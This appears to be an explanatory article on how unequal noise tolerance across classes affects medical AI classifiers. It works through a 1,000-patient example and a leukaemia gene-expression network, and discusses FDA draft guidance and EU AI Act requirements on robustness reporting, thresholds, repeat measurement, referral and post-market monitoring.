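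## Judging a medical classifier with uneven tolerance

Remedies rarely make every class equally tolerant of noise, so a hospital has to decide whether it can accept the remaining gap. Average accuracy is a poor guide when few patients are ill.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the rest are healthy, and a classifier classifies 95% of each group correctly. Noise then flips 20% of the correct "ill" answers and 1% of the correct "healthy" ones, and corrects no errors. Overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 92.2%, but the share of ill patients the classifier detects falls from 95% to 76%. If the two flip rates are swapped, overall accuracy falls to 77.8%, but the classifier still detects 94% of the ill patients.

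| | No noise | Noise mostly flips "ill" | Noise mostly flips "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 92.2% | 77.8% |
| Ill patients detected, of 100 | 95 | 76 | 94 |
| False alarms among 900 healthy patients | 45 | 54 | 216 |
| Share of "ill" answers that are right | 68% | 59% | 30% |
| Ill patients among those called healthy | 1 in 172 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 116 |

Both noisy columns have the same B_R (0.24), the same gap in safe inputs (19 percentage points) and the same worst-class robust accuracy (76%). None of these scores depends on which class is the ill one, so none can replace a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is.

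Average accuracy is even more misleading when the illness is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill, noise that mostly flips "ill" answers lowers overall accuracy by only 1.1 points, but the classifier still misses 24% of ill patients.

### What each error costs

Let k be the harm of missing an ill patient divided by the harm of a false alarm. When noise mostly flips "ill" answers, it adds 19 missed patients and 8.55 false alarms. When it mostly flips "healthy" answers, it adds 0.95 missed patients and 171 false alarms. The total harm is equal when

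19k + 8.55 = 0.95k + 171

which gives k = 9. If missing a patient is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, fragile "ill" answers do more harm than fragile "healthy" ones.

The break-even value is the number of healthy patients per ill patient, so it depends on where the hospital uses the classifier. In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, the break-even value is 9, so with k = 20 fragile "ill" answers are the worse problem. In a screening programme where 1% are ill, the break-even value is 99, and with the same k fragile "healthy" answers do more harm because there are many more healthy people to alarm.

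The value of k also depends on what happens after the test. Missing a patient who will be tested again next week is less serious than missing one who won't be, and a false alarm that leads to a blood test is less serious than one that leads to surgery. With more than two classes, each kind of error needs its own penalty. Bosman and colleagues give the example of a 130 km/h speed limit sign, which is far more dangerous to misread as a stop sign than as a 120 km/h limit.

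Leukaemia doesn't fit the division into ill and healthy, because patients with AML and ALL both need treatment. Golub and colleagues noted that drug combinations for ALL generally included corticosteroids, vincristine, methotrexate and asparaginase, while most of those for AML relied on daunorubicin and cytarabine. Giving patients the drugs for the other disease could still produce a remission, but it cured far fewer of them and caused needless side effects. Treatment has changed since 1999, but doctors still treat the two diseases differently, so misclassifying AML as ALL is not a safe error.

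A flip harms the patient only if doctors act on it. Specialists also examine the cells' appearance, surface proteins and chromosomes, and a conflict with those results should make them doubt the network's answer.

### Why the leukaemia test supports no clinical conclusion

The network's test accuracy of 94.12% comes from 32 correct answers out of 34. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%, which is too wide for a decision about treatment.

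The noise result is just as uncertain for new patients. Naseer and colleagues found no AML flips at ±11% noise, but the network correctly classified only 12 to 14 of the AML test patients. If this noise could flip the classification of a share f of all such patients, the chance of seeing no flips among n of them would be (1 − f)ⁿ. Even if f were about a fifth, a sample this small would show no flips about one time in 20.

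A hospital would need 59 correctly classified AML patients, with no flips, to show with 95% confidence that noise can flip the classification of fewer than 5% of such patients. For a limit of 1%, it would need 299, also with no flips. In the 1,000-patient example, where 10% are ill and the classifier detects 95% of them, the hospital would have to test about 3,150 people to find 299 correctly classified ill patients.

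Trying more noise patterns on the same patients doesn't solve this, because repeated observations of one patient are correlated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that ignoring this correlation makes confidence intervals too narrow.

The network's design also limits its use. It has only two outputs, so it would label even a healthy person or someone with another blood disease as "ALL" or "AML". It relies on five genes measured with 1990s technology, and a modern instrument may give readings on a different scale. Disease and age are also linked in its training data. The FDA describes this problem, in which a model may wrongly rely on demographic information because one group of patients had the disease more often in the training data.

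### Testing a device that reads medical images

Naseer's two medical networks use a handful of measurements, while the class-by-class results of Benz, Nanda, Bosman and their colleagues come from everyday photographs, faces and handwritten digits. These results are a good reason to suspect that a classifier for chest X-rays or skin lesions tolerates noise better in some classes than in others. They don't establish its flip rates, because the weakest class can change with the network and the kind of noise, even within a single dataset. A hospital therefore needs results for the actual device, tested with the hospital's own equipment and patients.

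The test should include disturbances the hospital can expect. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, mention the switch to a new X-ray machine, which can alter the format or presentation of the images. The FDA lists shifted or rotated images, changes in light and random noise. It expects sensitivity to such changes to be a particular problem for software on ordinary smartphones, such as apps that analyse skin lesions.

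The FDA also suggests precision studies, in which staff measure the same patients repeatedly and calculate how much the device's output varies. Repeatability is agreement under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement when conditions such as the operator or machine change. These studies provide realistic noise, but the standard deviation of the output, which is how they usually summarize it, may not reveal robustness bias.

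Suppose a device gives each patient a probability of illness and answers "ill" above 0.5. Repeated measurements of the same patient give probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.05, whether the patient is ill or healthy. If a typical ill patient scores 0.58 and a typical healthy one 0.2, noise flips the answer in about 5% of the ill patient's measurements and almost none of the healthy patient's, because the ill patient's score is much closer to the threshold. The study should therefore count how often the answer changes in each class, as well as measure how much the scores vary.

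Filters that reject poor images can also hide a gap. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of two skin disease devices with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs as low quality. That device appears more accurate, perhaps only because it rejects difficult cases. The FDA recommends examining the rejected cases and recalculating the results as if the device had misclassified all of them.

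In the 1,000-patient example, suppose a filter rejected exactly the 19 ill patients whose correct answers the noise flips. The device would then detect 76 of the remaining 81 ill patients, or 94%, which looks almost as good as its rate without noise. Counting the rejected patients as errors lowers the rate to 76 out of 100. If staff retest the rejected patients successfully, the filter has worked as intended, but an audit still needs to report that it rejected 19% of ill patients.

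### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include AI-enabled medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for these products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems that are not part of regulated products, such as some used in education and employment, must comply from 2 December 2027.

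The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article sets no minimum level and does not require separate results for each class.

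The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions to include the level of robustness the provider tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also describe performance for specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Patients with AML are arguably such a group, but the wording more naturally fits groups that doctors can identify before the test, such as children, than groups defined only by the test result. A provider could probably comply without reporting noise tolerance for each diagnosis.

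Nolte and colleagues find that the Act treats accidental disturbances as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. An audit with instrument noise would therefore help to meet the robustness requirement, and one with adversarial attacks would help to meet the cybersecurity requirement. The wording is stricter for accidents, which systems must be "as resilient as possible" to, than for attacks, to which they must only be "resilient". The required level of resilience remains unclear. It depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some remaining risk.

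They also point out that developers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on clean and disturbed data, so a different accuracy measure can make the same model look more robust. In the example where noise mostly flips "ill" answers, a provider could correctly report either a 2.8-point loss in overall accuracy or a 19-point loss in the share of ill patients detected. The Act leaves the choice of measure to the provider, and Nolte and colleagues want technical standards and Commission guidelines to cover how to make that choice.

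Those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The remaining standards could still require robustness results for each class.

The duties of medical device makers may also change. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new provision that lets the Commission limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027.

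### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's guidance is still a draft and would not be binding even when final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA draft comes closer than the AI Act to recommending that noise tolerance be reported by class. It recommends reporting measures such as sensitivity, the share of ill patients a device detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. For a device with two possible answers, these are its accuracies on the two classes. The FDA also wants a confidence interval for each estimate, and it warns that results for the whole population can mask poor performance in a subgroup. Its suggested subgroups include sex, age, race, disease variables, clinical site and equipment.

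Separately, the FDA recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" where the risk justifies it. Its recommendations on validation don't ask for sensitivity and specificity under noise. A manufacturer could report both measures on clean data but only overall accuracy for the robustness test, which would hide the fall in sensitivity from 95% to 76%.

Unless a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA expects the study to include only a reasonable number of its members, which may be too few for a firm statistical conclusion. A rare disease subtype could therefore be much more fragile than the others without the study showing it. Neither the FDA's draft nor the AI Act prevents a hospital from asking for more, so it could require class-by-class results under noise before buying.

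### When unequal tolerance is acceptable

A gap between classes matters little if both can withstand more noise than the instrument produces. If measurement errors almost never exceed 11%, the leukaemia network's gap makes no practical difference to the tested patients.

Unequal tolerance can also be intentional, and it can be the right choice. A screening test should usually lean towards "ill", because further tests can correct a false alarm but a missed patient may not come back. Developers can achieve this by moving the decision boundary away from the ill patients, which creates robustness bias.

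The hospital must be able to handle the extra tests, though. In the 1,000-patient example, the classifier sends 140 people for further tests when there is no noise and 310 when noise mostly flips "healthy" answers. If the hospital has room for only 150, the extra false alarms will delay the diagnosis of people who are ill.

Differences in the harm caused by errors are a much weaker justification for unequal tolerance between groups of patients with the same disease. A missed melanoma is as dangerous on dark skin as on light skin, so if poor lighting makes a device miss more melanomas on dark skin, the device needs fixing or a clear limit on its use. The leukaemia network's gap is also hard to justify by differences in harm, since mistaking either disease for the other can lead to the wrong treatment.

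The hospital should set its limits before it sees the results, as the FDA recommends for acceptance criteria in general. For example, it might allow realistic noise to flip at most 2% of correct "ill" answers and 10% of correct "healthy" ones. If it sets them afterward, it can too easily find a reason to accept the observed gap.

### Changing the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives reliable probabilities, and missing an illness does k times as much harm as a false alarm. Answering "ill" then does less expected harm than answering "healthy" whenever the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + k), so the threshold should be set there. With k = 9 the threshold is 10%, much lower than the usual 50%.

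A lower threshold can also protect ill patients against noise. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and means of 0 for healthy patients and 3.29 for ill ones. A threshold of 1.645 classifies 95% of each group correctly. Suppose also that a badly prepared sample lowers the score by 0.7.

| Threshold | Good samples: ill detected of 100, false alarms of 900 | Poor samples: ill detected of 100, false alarms of 900 |
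|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 95, 45 | 83, 9 |
| 1.2 | 98, 104 | 92, 26 |

The lower threshold detects nine more ill patients when the samples are poor, but it causes 59 extra false alarms when they are good, which will be most of the time in a well-run laboratory. Better sample preparation would avoid this trade-off.

### Repeating the measurement

Whether a second measurement helps depends on what a 20% flip rate means. It could mean that noise has an independent one-in-five chance of flipping the classifier's answer each time an ill patient is measured. In that case, measuring everyone twice and answering "ill" if either result is "ill" would raise the number detected from 76 to 91 out of 100, and false alarms from 54 to 62.

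A flip rate of one fifth could also mean that the same patients' results flip every time, perhaps because a scanner always darkens the image in the same way. A second scan on that machine would then detect no additional patients. Repeated measurements from a precision study can show whether the same results flip each time, but an audit based on worst-case noise can't.

Averaging several readings has the same limitation. If a patient's true reading is one standard deviation of instrument error from the boundary, a single measurement gives the wrong answer 16% of the time, and the average of four independent measurements is wrong 2% of the time. If half of the error variance comes from the sample itself and is the same in all four measurements, the average is still wrong 10% of the time. The laboratory should then take a new sample instead of measuring the old one again.

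Few patients may need this extra work, because only a few in the leukaemia test were close to the decision boundary. Naseer and colleagues also suggest saving the most costly, precise measurements for the inputs the network is most sensitive to.

### Referring uncertain cases to a clinician

A device can check each new patient's noise tolerance and refer anyone whose classification might change. The check has to cover slightly more noise than the instrument produces. If a gene's true reading is 1,000 and an 11% error lowers it to 890, the measured value must rise by 12.4% to return to 1,000. A search within ±12.4% of the measured values therefore always includes the true ones, provided it covers every value in that range and not just whole percentages.

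If the network gives the same answer throughout the range, noise of up to 11% cannot have changed it. If the answer varies, the device refers the patient. This catches every flip that such noise causes, but not the errors that the network would make without noise. Patients in a fragile class will still be referred more often, so the gap remains, but it creates more work for clinicians instead of more wrong diagnoses.

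In the 1,000-patient example, this check would refer at least 28 people when noise mostly flips "ill" answers and at least 172 when it mostly flips "healthy" ones. It would also refer some patients whose answers are right but close to the boundary. Referral is therefore most practical when noise mostly flips "ill" answers, which is also when average accuracy hides the most harm. If clinicians correctly diagnose 90% of the 19 ill patients whose answers were flipped, the number of ill patients detected rises from 76 to 93 out of 100.

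An exact check may take too long for a large image classifier. Bosman and colleagues found that the individual images easiest to flip in one network are not always the easiest in another, so a second network could help. The device could refer patients when the two networks disagree, but it would miss any flips that both networks share.

The hospital should also compare clinicians' diagnoses with and without the network's answer, because clinicians who see the answer first may just accept it. For devices that support a human decision, the FDA recommends considering how well the user and the device perform together.

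### Watching for flips after installation

The FDA also encourages manufacturers to monitor devices in use, because patients, equipment and data can change. The simplest method is to track how often the device classifies patients as ill, which doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses. This works well if noise mostly flips "healthy" results to "ill", since the number of "ill" results per 1,000 patients then rises from 140 to 310.

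If noise mostly flips "ill" answers, the number of "ill" answers falls only from 140 to about 130, because extra false alarms partly make up for the missed patients. Chance alone often causes a difference that large. Detecting the change reliably would take over 8,000 patients, and by then noise would have caused the device to miss about 160 more ill people. A hospital that worries about this kind of flip should regularly check the diagnoses of randomly chosen patients whom the device called healthy, and remeasure stored samples from patients known to be ill.
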